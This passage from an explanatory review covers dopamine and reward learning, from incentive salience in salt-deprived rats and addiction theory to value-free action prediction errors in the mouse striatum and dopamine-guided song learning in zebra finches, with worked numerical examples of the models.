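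A negative κ would also flip the sign, but it would reverse the order of the rewards. Suppose a rat values three salt solutions at −1, −2 and −3, with the strongest the worst. Multiplying by −1 makes the strongest solution the best. Adding 2.5 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the mildest solution the best. Zhang and colleagues argue that real reversals usually preserve the order, as adding does.

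The model describes the reversal better than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues choose between multiplying and adding depending on whether the value changes sign, and the formula doesn't predict how large κ should be for a given loss of sodium. κ must also be specific to salt, because the sugar lever became no more attractive. A stored value of −1 doesn't identify the outcome it refers to, so the rat must also remember that this lever predicts salt.

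### Separating "wanting" from prediction and "liking"

Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment that separates all three parts of reward. Rats learned a fixed sequence of an early cue, a late cue and then sugar. The prediction error is largest at the early cue, because that cue predicts everything that follows. "Wanting" should be greatest at the late cue, just before the sugar, and "liking" at the sugar itself. The rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more during the late cue than the early one.

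Some of the rats then received repeated, binge-like doses of amphetamine, which makes dopamine systems more reactive for a long time. A month later the researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives output from the nucleus accumbens, both with and without a fresh dose of the drug. The earlier binges and the fresh dose each shifted the neurons' firing toward the late cue, and the two together shifted it further. The researchers concluded that the drug had amplified "wanting" without changing prediction or "liking". Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a neuron firing most to the late cue signals "wanting", which is reasonable but hard to check from recordings alone.

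### Desire without a good prospect

Berridge (2023), in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, draws the general conclusion from this work that desire is distinct from a prediction of gain. People usually want what they expect to like, often because they liked it before. But "wanting" has its own rules, so an animal can "want" something it remembers as bad, or even expects to be bad.

Berridge uses the salt experiment as an example of wanting what is remembered to be disgusting, and he also describes a case of wanting what is predicted to hurt. In work published in 2020, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and colleagues used light to activate neurons in rats' central amygdala whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats returned to the rod and shocked themselves repeatedly. This is stronger evidence for Berridge's claim than the salt experiment because the rod kept hurting, whereas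 the salt turned out to taste good. But it depends on showing that the light was not itself a reward that the rats tolerated the shocks to get.

The claim also supports the incentive sensitization theory of addiction, which Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993. In the 1980s researchers found that the effects of some drugs grow with repeated use. Rats given spaced doses of amphetamine or cocaine ran about more and released more dopamine each time, and the change lasted for months or years. If dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitized drug user would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, which doesn't match addiction. If dopamine produces "wanting", repeated use would make the user want the drug more and more, while the pleasure stayed the same or declined.

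Robinson and Berridge add that a sensitized dopamine system overreacts to things associated with the drug, such as the sight of it or a place where the person used to take it, rather than being overactive all the time. These reactions produce short bursts of intense "wanting", which can explain why people relapse months after the distress of withdrawal has ended. Theories that treat addiction mainly as an escape from withdrawal have more difficulty explaining such relapses, or why cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms can be modest and brief. A recent meta-analysis cited in the review found that a one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use and relapse.

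The theory applies only to some people. Between 25 and 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4 percent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop a drug problem. Robinson and Berridge accept that many others take drugs for company, for pleasure or to relieve distress, and can stop if they choose.

Researchers also dispute whether addiction strengthens or weakens the dopamine response. Nora Volkow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that addiction weakens dopamine release, so the reward system responds less to drugs and to everything else. Robinson and Berridge's evidence for the opposite change comes largely from animals. Both positions could be partly true if the system responds weakly in general but strongly to drug cues, but anyone proposing a theory that allows for both needs to state in advance which response to expect in a given test.

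The salt experiment supports the theory less than it may seem to. Robinson and Berridge argue that if a change in the brain's state can turn disgust into attraction, it could make cravings for already pleasant things far stronger. The experiment does show that desire can change without new learning. But a rat short of sodium needs salt and will enjoy it, and nothing comparable makes another dose of cocaine good for an addicted person. Evidence for the theory's account of the irrational part of addiction has to come from elsewhere, such as the cocaine users who kept choosing a button they called worthless.

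### One value or two

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has long objected to treating "wanting" and "liking" as separate systems. He argues that when genes specify a stimulus as a reward, they must make an animal both like it and work to get it, since liking food without seeking it would be no use. In his view, a single reward value can explain both, and wanting and liking diverge mainly when an action has become a habit, which an animal may repeat whether or not the result is still rewarding.

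Bodily needs fit easily into his view. *Reward-specific satiety and motivation* (Rolls et al., 2025) presents a model in which the orbitofrontal cortex computes how hunger or satiety for a particular reward changes its value. On the same principle, a sodium shortage would make salt more valuable, and that one value would make the rats both lick their paws and approach the lever. This fits what the salt rats did, since their "wanting" and "liking" reversed together.

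The single-value view is harder to reconcile with the results from rats that had lost their dopamine and mice that had too much of it. In both groups effort changed but taste reactions did not, and habit is an unlikely explanation for a rat that stops eating altogether. A defender could reply that taste reactions are a poor measure of the value that guides choices, because the brainstem can produce them without the forebrain. The experiments would then show only that effort can change while a reflex stays the same. The reactions do change with illness and sodium shortage, which is evidence that they are more than a reflex, but it doesn't settle what they measure.

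### A planner that consults its body

The other objection is that the salt rats may have been planning. Sutton and Barto's planning rat kept a list of what each box in the maze was worth, and a rat with only such a list would have failed the salt test. Its entry for salt would have been −1, because salt had never been worth anything else to it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, concede that such a rat would have failed, but they describe a planner that could have passed.

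In their account, the lever makes the rat anticipate a specific outcome, an intense taste of salt, rather than just something bad. The rat's brain then works out the current value of that taste to its body. The simplest mechanism comes from Ivan Pavlov, who suggested that a cue activates some of the same sensory regions as the thing it predicts. If the lever partly activates the brain's response to salt, a sodium shortage could change that activity much as it changes the response to the taste itself. This would also explain why rats licked their paws at a metal lever. Homeostatic models, which define reward by how far an outcome moves the body toward balance, can produce the same value.

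This narrows the dispute, since Berridge is on both sides of it. Robinson and Berridge agree that the rat must have remembered the salty taste separately from its unpleasantness. The remaining question is whether the brain's new estimate counts as a prediction. If the rat in effect predicted that salt would now be good, then its desire followed its prediction. The experiment would then have separated desire only from memory, and Berridge's stronger claim, that desire can separate from any prediction, would need evidence from other cases.

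The planning account also has a weakness. Rats sometimes keep pursuing a food after it has made them sick, as Adams's rats did after 500 rewarded presses. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may make a rat's predictions vaguer, so that it expects something juicy and pleasant, say, rather than the taste of watermelon. Such a rat might keep seeking watermelon that had made it sick until it tasted it again. This is possible, but if predictions can be specific when an animal adjusts and vague when it doesn't, it is hard to think of behavior that would count against planning, unless the theory also specifies how much training makes them vague.

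### Results that would separate the views

One useful test would compare how the same rat responds to a cue and how it performs an action. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier reports in which sodium-starved rats failed to perform actions that would have earned them salt, and began to do so only after tasting salt in their new state. An experimenter could teach thirsty rats to pull a chain for mildly salty water, and separately teach them that a lever predicts salt. The rats would then face a sodium shortage for the first time, with both the lever and the chain available but no salt. If a single value controls both responses, the rats should approach the lever and pull the chain more. If they approach the lever but leave the chain alone, that would count against the single-value view. Dayan and Berridge could still explain this result, since they allow that planning an action may require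 retasting the outcome even when responding to a cue does not.

Giving rats a drug would test more directly whether desire can separate from prediction, and the sequence of early cue, late cue and sugar suits this test well. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the early cue has a learned value of 0.9 and the late cue 1. Suppose that amphetamine then doubles the rat's desire for the sugar. In the multiplying version of Zhang's model, κ acts only on the reward attached to the cue the rat is facing, so the late cue rises to 2 and the early cue stays at 0.9. A planner that now expects the sugar to be twice as good should raise both, the early cue to 1.8 and the late cue to 2.

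The recordings from the ventral pallidum look more like the first pattern, but behavior would be more convincing evidence than firing rates. The experimenter should measure how strongly each cue attracts the rat and count its "liking" reactions to the sugar under the same dose. If only the late cue becomes more attractive and the rat "likes" the sugar no more than before, its desire has grown without a better prediction to explain it. If both cues become more attractive together, the drug has probably changed what the rat expects.

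## Mouse dopamine signals that teach without reporting reward

In some parts of the striatum, dopamine seems unrelated to reward, although both sides of the dispute over the salt rats assume a link, whether they think dopamine drives "wanting" or helps an animal learn what to expect. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied one of these parts in mice and concluded that dopamine there strengthens whatever the animal has been doing.

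### Low tones, high tones

In their task, a thirsty mouse pokes its nose into a central port and hears a short burst of overlapping tones. It can then get water from a port on one side if most of the tones are low (5 to 10 kilohertz), or on the other side if most are high (20 to 40 kilohertz).

The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which receives input from the auditory cortex. Trained mice made more mistakes when the researchers silenced this region with a drug, but not when they silenced an inner part of the dorsal striatum. In 11 other mice, they destroyed the tail of the striatum before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and never became as accurate. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that supply the region had a similar effect, although the mice moved between the ports as quickly as before.

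To find out what the dopamine was responding to, the researchers gave mice a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it and measured the glow through an implanted optical fiber. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when water came and dipped when it didn't, as the classic account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, the outcome made almost no difference. Dopamine there rose when the mouse started moving toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, even when the researchers left out the sound. It also rose when the mouse turned that way while wandering around an open arena, and sharper turns produced larger rises.

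The researchers excluded eight mice because fibers aimed at the tail had picked up responses to reward, which other laboratories had not seen there. These exclusions could make the tail look less responsive to reward than it is. This is less of a worry because they examined the brains of six of the eight to confirm that the fibers had missed the tail.

### Errors about actions

Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether dopamine that rises with movement is an action prediction error, rather than a signal that simply helps the animal move. This error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was predicted to take that action in that situation. In its simplest form, the error is 1 minus the strength of the prediction, and the prediction then moves toward 1 by a fraction of the error set by the learning rate.

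Suppose a mouse turns left after a low tone four times in a row and gets water only the first three times. Both predictions start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5, as in the earlier example of the light.

| Trial | Result of turning left | Reward prediction error | Action prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Water | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Water | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | No water | −0.875 | 0.125 |

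The two errors are identical as long as the water keeps coming. When a left turn brings no water, the expected value of turning left falls from 0.875 to about 0.44, but the predicted tendency to turn left rises from 0.875 to about 0.94 because the mouse turned left again. The error in this second prediction depends only on the mouse's actions, so the researchers call it value-free.

An action prediction error should shrink as a mouse gets used to the task, and dopamine in the tail fell over training. The number of trials a mouse had done explained more of this decline than changes in its speed and turning did. The signal was also smaller on average when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, trained mice made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation, and dopamine in the tail rose. The dopamine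 response to the sound in the ventral striatum fell, because white noise did not yet predict water. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected changed dopamine in the ventral striatum but not detectably in the tail.

Most of these comparisons come from six to ten mice, and no single one is decisive. For instance, a novelty signal would also respond to white noise. But the researchers compared their recordings with models of movement, novelty and salience (how much a stimulus stands out), and none matched the whole pattern.

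### Triggering the signal with light

The researchers next used light to release extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as the mouse left the central port, on trials when the sound indicated the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased toward that opposite side. The extra dopamine did not bias their choice on the trial when it was released, so it seems to have changed what they learned. The same stimulation had no effect when it came at the moment of reward.

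The mice did not seek out this dopamine. In a free-choice test, they favored a port where they received stimulation in the ventral striatum, but not one where they received it in the tail of the striatum. They also neither preferred nor avoided a place where they received stimulation in the tail of the striatum. So this signal changed the mice's behavior without becoming something they pursued, unlike the stimulation in the experiments on self-stimulating rats.

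Naturally occurring dopamine seemed to work the same way. In four mice, after a larger dopamine rise in the tail of the striatum on one trial, the mouse was more likely to repeat its choice on the next, and its path tended to be more like the previous one.

### How a repeated choice becomes a habit

An animal that learned only from action prediction errors would never learn the task. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated such a learner, and it started out choosing at random and kept doing so, since it learned only to repeat what it had done before. A simulated actor-critic that learned from reward could master the task by itself, but a learner with both systems was faster. Once the reward-trained part began to pick the correct port for each sound, the value-free part strengthened those choices.

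The simulation also shows how control could pass from one system to the other. The actor's associations were set to fade when reward prediction errors were small, as they are once the animal expects its water. The value-free associations did not fade, so they gradually took over. The mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

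On this account, a mouse first turns left after a low tone because doing so has brought water, and later because it has usually turned left after that tone. The habit still reflects past reward, and Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that it can be thought of as storing the long-term value of a choice. This can be useful because one unrewarded trial should not undo weeks of experience. In primates, associations stored in the matching region last more than 100 days without reinforcement.

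It also offers an explanation for Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing for pellets that repelled them. An association with no information about the pellets cannot change when the pellets become disgusting. This argument rests on the models, however. The evidence from the mice concerns how the tail takes over, and does not show that they would keep turning left for water they no longer wanted.

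### Threats, neutral cues and one-sided mice

Dopamine in the same region also responds to danger. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, recorded from dopamine fibers in the tail of the striatum and found that their activity was stronger for newer or more intense stimuli but did not depend on reward value. When they destroyed the neurons that send these fibers, the animals still backed away from new or intense stimuli at first but did not keep avoiding them as normal animals do. This suggests that the dopamine reinforces avoidance but does not cause the initial retreat.

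When Menegas and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine in the tail of the striatum during a choice task, mice avoided the option that delivered it. Greenstreet and colleagues saw no such avoidance, even with more light than they needed to change the mice's choices. They did find responses to threats in the same mice and region as the action signal, so they don't dispute the recordings. They suggest that two genetically different groups of dopamine neurons may reach the tail, one for threats and one for movement. If so, the two laboratories may have stimulated different mixtures of these neurons, but neither experiment tested this.

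Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, looked for prediction errors about cues that are neither good nor bad. They played rats pairs of these cues, with A always followed by B and C always followed by D, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the inner part of the dorsal striatum in 14 rats. All four cues at first produced similar bursts of dopamine, which shrank as the cues became familiar. But the bursts to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than the bursts to A and C.

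In another five rats, Costa and colleagues reversed the order after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The bursts to B and D returned at once. The rats had heard these cues many times and never with food, so neither novelty nor reward can explain the return. The most natural explanation is that dopamine was responding to an error about which cue would come next. These experiments only measured dopamine, so they did not show that the rats needed it to learn the pairs.

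The rats had learned the pairs, though. After the researchers paired B with food and D with nothing, they played A and C alone. Six control rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although A had never come with food. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that A went with B and that B came with food. Eight rats given a drug to suppress their orbitofrontal cortex during this test didn't show this difference, although they still responded more to B than to D.

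The dopamine signal can also differ between animals doing the same task for the same reward. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel in response to a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen. Thirty of them reached at least 70 percent accuracy, typically after 19 days. Some used the patterns on both sides. Others relied on only one side, for example turning the wheel one way when they saw a pattern on the left and the other way when they didn't. This works just as well because whenever a pattern appears, it is on one side or the other.

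A mouse's eventual strategy was predictable from its first days, when it was still ignoring the patterns. Mice with an early bias to the left tended to learn the left pattern, and those with a bias to the right tended to learn the right one. Dopamine responses in the outer part of the dorsal striatum depended on the strategy. In a mouse that used only the left pattern, that pattern came to trigger a dopamine burst and the right one did not.

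The water triggered only a small dopamine burst after the pattern the mouse used and a large one after the pattern it ignored. This is hard to explain with a reward prediction error that uses everything the mouse could know. If a one-sided mouse is right nine times in ten on both sides, it should expect a reward of 0.9 after either pattern, and the water should produce an error of 0.1 each time. The dopamine seemed to correct predictions that the mouse made from the patterns, and the absence of a pattern didn't count as a pattern. When Liebana and colleagues manipulated the dopamine with light, it changed only these associations, whereas reward itself had a broader effect.

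They also found that turning the wheel hardly affected dopamine in this region. Greenstreet and colleagues have proposed that all movement-related dopamine in the striatum may be action prediction error, and that the outer dorsal striatum is a likely place for it because of that area's role in habits. The two findings may be compatible, because the mice turning the wheel had their heads fixed and so made no large turns of the body. But the wheel result is a reason to be careful about extending the result from the tail to the rest of the striatum.

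### Four things "many signals" can mean

The threat signal suggests that different dopamine neurons may deal with different rewards, if "rewards" includes things to avoid. *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (Siciliano, Mills and Tye, 2018), a commentary on the work by Menegas and colleagues, describes value and threat as separate axes along which dopamine influences behavior. If the tail of the striatum treated threats as negative rewards on the same scale as the ventral striatum, it should also respond to water, in the opposite direction.

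Neurons can also differ in their input features, the aspects of the situation that go into their predictions. The one-sided mice, for example, all worked for water, but their dopamine neurons used different patterns to predict it.

The two errors also concern different things, the animal's own action in the tail and a neutral cue in Costa's rats. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a third example, in rats that drank chocolate or vanilla milk and liked both equally. Dopamine neurons fired more when an extra drop arrived, and also when the flavor changed but the amount stayed the same.

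Finally, neurons can differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises, and so learn different predictions for the same reward. Suppose a cue leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and to nothing otherwise. A neuron that weights both kinds of error equally settles on a prediction of 5. If it gives positive errors three times as much weight, it settles on the prediction V where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. With the weights reversed, it settles on 2.5. Together, the predictions of such neurons reflect the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this arrangement in dopamine neurons, with differences between neurons that project to different parts of the striatum.

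These differences can occur together, and a recording that shows two neurons behaving differently doesn't identify which of them is responsible.

### One reward behind many neurons

Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from 303 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 20 mice while the mice ran through a virtual maze with a T-junction at the end. Towers appeared on either side, and the mice got water if they turned toward the side with more towers. Some neurons responded to towers on one side, some to where the mouse was in the maze and others to the direction it was facing, but they mostly responded to the water in the same way.

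According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Engelhard brought the puzzling data to Nathaniel Daw, who advised him to fit them to the standard reward prediction error model. Daw, Engelhard and their collaborators then worked out what has become known as the feature-specific model. It starts from the fact that a brain estimates value from many features of a situation. Each feature φ (phi) has a learned weight w, and the value is the sum of the weighted features:

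V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

In the classic picture, the brain adds up this sum before it reaches the dopamine neurons, so that every neuron receives the same total. In the feature-specific model, each neuron receives only its own part, together with an equal share of the reward:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

Here N is the number of parts, and φᵢ′ is the feature at the next moment. The δᵢ add up to the ordinary reward prediction error. For example, suppose one neuron's feature is a tower on the left, with a weight of 0.6, and another's is a place near the end of the maze, with a weight of 0.3. Both features are present until the outcome and then disappear, and γ is 1.

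| Event | Tower neuron | Place neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature appears | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reward of 1 arrives | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward fails to come | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

In recordings from the maze, one of these cells would look like a tower neuron and the other like a place neuron. But at the outcome, each responds 0.5 more to reward than to no reward. Their summed response is the same as if the brain had only one kind of dopamine neuron, which expected a reward of 0.9. Each dopamine fiber branches so widely that its targets may receive something close to this sum. If the signals don't mix completely, different regions will learn about different features, and a cue handled by one region should not block learning about a cue handled by another.

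Daw and his collaborators trained an artificial neural network on a simplified version of the maze, with a single reward for correct turns, and divided its prediction error into 64 parts. The parts varied much as the neurons did, and some responded to a repeating wall pattern unrelated to reward. The model also predicts that neurons that seem to respond to towers are actually responding to how each tower changes the chance of reward. The recordings supported this, because neurons that preferred towers on one side fired much more when a new tower added to that side's lead than when that side was behind.

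The model therefore shows that differences among dopamine neurons don't prove that they serve different goals. But it gives every neuron a share of the reward, so it can't account for dopamine in the tail of the striatum, which barely responds to reward. Its builders intended it mainly to explain differences between neighboring neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and they accept that distant regions may have different functions.

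It fits the one-sided learners better. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, used a similar wheel task and found that dopamine fibers in the inner dorsal striatum responded to patterns on the opposite side before the mice had received any reward. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side. Stimulating the fibers when a pattern appeared also improved performance on that side. The researchers connect this to the feature-specific model, since each part of the striatum may start out ready to learn about different features. Liebana and colleagues, however, saw no dopamine response to the patterns in this region during the first days. The results may differ because Pan-Vazquez and colleagues measured activity in the fibers, while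 Liebana and colleagues measured released dopamine.

### Schultz's defense

Schultz accepts that dopamine neurons do more than produce the fast prediction-error response. He lists an even earlier response to any striking stimulus, and slower changes that accompany movement, risk, arousal and the expectation of reward. He therefore rejects the idea that one brain structure has one function, but still proposes that the prediction-error response draws animals toward the best rewards available. He also counts differences in sensitivity to good and bad surprises as support, because they correspond to an efficient form of temporal-difference learning.

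Schultz's cycle of rising predictions stops only when the animal can find nothing better. This differs from theories in which an error brings the body back to a fixed setpoint, as a thermostat does with temperature. Schultz argues that an animal will choose a large, familiar reward over a small, surprising one. Only the surprising reward produces a burst when it arrives, but the cue for the large reward already triggers a bigger burst.

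Schultz's argument depends on animals being attracted to dopamine bursts, and there is good evidence of this for the neurons that rats and monkeys will work to stimulate. That evidence doesn't apply to the tail, where mice were indifferent to extra dopamine in one laboratory and avoided it in another. Costa's results are also hard to reconcile with Schultz's division of the dopamine response into parts. A response to any striking stimulus should not depend on whether another neutral cue came first, but in Costa's rats it did. Schultz could allow the early response to depend on prediction, but then dopamine's fast signals would include prediction errors unrelated to reward.

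Schultz attributes some choices to reward signals other than dopamine, in other brain regions. He says, for example, that he will always go for a good piece of chocolate, even when it is no better than he expected. His defense is therefore compatible with most of the findings here if it covers only some dopamine neurons, but as an account of dopamine in general, it leaves out the neurons that supply the tail of the striatum.

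### What each kind of variety implies for motivation

If dopamine neurons deal with different rewards, the animal may have competing goals. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) confronted mice with a moving object while the mice were pursuing a reward. The mice failed to get the reward at first but later improved. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum promoted avoidance. To predict what such an animal will do, we need to know both how much it values the reward and how its brain settles the conflict.

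Mice that use different input features don't necessarily have different goals. A mouse that uses only the left pattern presumably wants water as much as one that uses both, but it relies on different information to get it. Liebana and colleagues saw this difference on some trials in which they left out the pattern and rewarded the mice at random. On these trials, a mouse that used only one pattern chose just as it did when the pattern it ignored was on the screen.

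Unequal sensitivity to good and bad surprises also leaves the animal's goal unchanged, but it could change how the animal pursues that goal. In the juice example, a learner that acted on the prediction of 7.5 would choose the gamble over a guaranteed 6 drops, while one that acted on 2.5 would take the guaranteed drops. Both want juice, but an observer who saw only their choices might conclude that the first likes risk for its own sake.

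How a prediction error affects motivation depends on what was predicted. Errors about neutral cues supply knowledge, which does not motivate an animal until something it wants depends on it. Costa's rats had no reason to care about A until B came to mean food, and then they went to the food port when they heard A. Errors about actions supply a tendency to act, which may have no goal. A well-trained mouse that turns left after every low tone usually wants the water. An experimenter could test whether the water still matters to the choice by making it unappealing, as Adams did with the pellets, and then playing the tone without giving any water. A mouse that still turned left as readily as before would be acting from habit.

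## Songbirds that learn from an internal judgment of their song

A young male zebra finch learns to sing without external rewards such as water, sugar or electric current. It memorizes the song of an adult tutor, often its father, usually by the age of 35 days. It then practices until its own song becomes a stable copy at around 90 days. Nobody feeds or praises the bird for a good attempt, so its own brain must judge each one.

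### Spoiling a syllable

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, looked for this judgment by making adult finches hear mistakes they had not made. A finch sings the same short series of syllables over and over. The researchers chose one syllable for each bird, and a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over about 44 percent of its renditions, picked at random. The sound was as loud as normal song and had similar frequencies. For some birds it was taken from another of their own syllables, and for the rest it was synthetic.

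The researchers recorded from 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 birds, and 17 reacted. Most of the 17 sent fibers to Area X, a part of the striatum that the bird needs to learn to sing. After a distorted syllable, these neurons fired 75 percent less on average. When the computer left the syllable alone, they fired a burst just after the distortion would have come. The undistorted syllable was no better than usual, but it was better than the bird had recently come to expect.

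To test this interpretation, the researchers distorted two syllables in each of ten birds, one more often than the other. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.51 from a syllable that the computer distorts 49 percent of the time. The prediction errors follow by subtraction:

| How often distorted | Error when clean | Rise in firing | Error when distorted | Fall in firing |
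|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | +0.49 | 67% | −0.51 | 59% |
| 20% | +0.20 | 22% | −0.80 | 63% |

The bursts fit the formula well. The dips were about the same size for both syllables, although the formula predicts a larger dip for the rarer mistake. Gadagkar and colleagues note that the dips of dopamine neurons in mammals also vary only weakly in size.

When the researchers played distorted and clean recordings of a bird's song while it was silent, the neurons responded to both in the same way. The distortion affected the neurons only when the bird heard it as a result of its own singing, so a simple dislike of the snippets does not explain the effect.

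Distortion can also change the song. In four birds, the computer distorted a syllable only when the bird sang it at a low pitch, or only at a high pitch, and the birds shifted their pitch away from the distorted versions. In other experiments, researchers used light to activate dopamine fibers in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher.

But an adult's song already matches its memory of the tutor's song, so the neurons could have been comparing each syllable with either that memory or the bird's own usual song. Distinguishing these possibilities requires birds that don't yet sing like their tutors.

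### Practice in young birds

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X of six young males aged 61 to 100 days, without altering what the birds heard. They followed 25 syllables and described each rendition with 124 acoustic measurements, so they could calculate how different any two renditions were. They counted a rendition as good if it was closer to the bird's eventual adult version of the syllable than the previous 11 renditions were on average.

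Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The dopamine response depended on how much better or worse the current attempt was than a weighted average of earlier ones, as in an actor-critic learner, and not just on its distance from a fixed goal. The same attempt could therefore produce a burst early in practice and a dip a few weeks later.

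Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. Within each block of 150 attempts, the researchers found the change in sound most closely associated with higher dopamine, and the bird's later attempts that day tended to shift in that direction.

Kasdin and colleagues measured the quality of each attempt by comparing it with the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's. This is a weakness because, if dopamine strengthened sounds at random, the song would still drift toward those sounds, and they would then count as close to the adult version. Another analysis makes random strengthening less likely. When a bird was adding an element of its tutor's syllable to its own, attempts that contained the element came with more dopamine than attempts that lacked it.

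The researchers also acknowledge they have not shown that dopamine causes the learning in young birds, which would require switching dopamine on or off during particular syllables. The evidence for a causal role comes mainly from adults. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports that Bengalese finches with depleted dopamine had trouble correcting errors they heard in their song, and suggests that dopamine may also affect how much effort the birds make.

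Dopamine may do more in song than signal how well a syllable was sung. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that dopamine bursts moved from later parts of the song to its beginning as the song matured, much as the burst in Schultz's monkeys moved from the juice to the light. When they used light to block dopamine signaling at the start of song sequences in adults, the song gradually and severely deteriorated.

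### A circuit that turns a memory into a reward

Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, identified a likely source of the dopamine neurons' information about the judgment of the song. This brain region receives input from auditory areas and sends fibers to the dopamine neurons. Damage to it impaired song learning, and its neurons responded quickly to disruptive sounds during singing but not when the bird was silent.

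Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose how such a region could learn to make the judgment. In their model, a single circuit both stores the tutor's song and compares the bird's own song with it, by learning to cancel the tutor's song.

The circuit has excitatory neurons, which respond to sound, and inhibitory neurons, which can quiet the excitatory ones. It also receives input from HVC, an area that controls singing. Each HVC neuron in the model fires at one moment in the song, so together they act as a clock. The model assumes that the clock also runs while a young bird listens to its tutor. This assumption has some support, because HVC neurons in young finches respond to the tutor's song.

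Suppose the tutor's second syllable strongly excites a neuron. When this neuron and an inhibitory neuron are active together, the connections between them strengthen. After many repetitions, the inhibition at that moment in the song is strong enough to cancel the excitation, and the neuron barely responds. The same happens for the other syllables until the whole circuit is nearly quiet during the tutor's song.

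When the young bird later sings, the clock runs again and the circuit applies the same inhibition, but the sound now comes from the bird's own voice. The inhibition cancels the response to a second syllable like the tutor's, while a wrong one excites neurons that the inhibition does not cover. The average activity of the excitatory neurons, r̄, therefore measures how far the syllable is from the tutor's.

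The last step is to turn this activity into reward by reversing its sign, so that a quieter circuit means a higher reward:

reward = −c × r̄

δ = reward − V(s)

Here c is a constant, which Gong and colleagues set to 10, and V(s) is the reward that the bird expects from that syllable. If the average activity is 0.05, the reward is −0.5. A bird that expected −0.8 gets a prediction error of +0.3, although the reward is negative. If it had put more of some frequency than usual into the syllable, it will put more of that frequency in next time. If the activity had been 0.1, the reward would have been −1 and the error −0.2, and the bird would put in less of that frequency. The highest reward is zero, which the bird gets when the circuit is silent.

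Gong and colleagues trained a simulated singer with only this reward, and it learned to copy a real finch's syllables within 2,500 trials. When they removed the circuit's memory of the tutor after training, the sound that produced the least activity became less like the tutor's song and closer to silence, and the singer learned poorly.

The researchers built four versions of the circuit, which differed in which connections could learn. They compared these with recordings from adult finches, including some made with noise played over the birds' syllables and some made after deafening. The version described here, with learning in the connections to and from inhibitory neurons, matched best. Because the recordings came from adults, the match doesn't show that young birds build the circuit this way. The model also merges several brain areas into one, and its singer mixes ready-made pieces of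 sound instead of controlling a voice. It shows that simple learning rules are enough to produce a reward from a memory, but whether finches use these rules has not yet been tested.

### One reward for two decisions

A bird that can judge its own song well still has to decide when to practice. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about making AI safe, used this problem in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) to argue against training a whole brain with one reward. The essay responds to "Reward Is Enough", a paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and others. Byrnes asks the reader to design a bird's brain that already contains an algorithm for scoring songs.

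Rewarding a bird for singing well gives it the least motivation to practice when it needs practice most. Suppose that song quality runs from 0 to 1, the reward equals the quality, and foraging is worth 0.5. A beginner with a quality of 0.2 will forage instead of practicing, while an expert at 0.9 will keep practicing with little left to learn. If the reward is instead 1 minus the quality, the beginner gets 0.8 for practicing, but if the same signal also trains its song, it will strengthen the worst notes.

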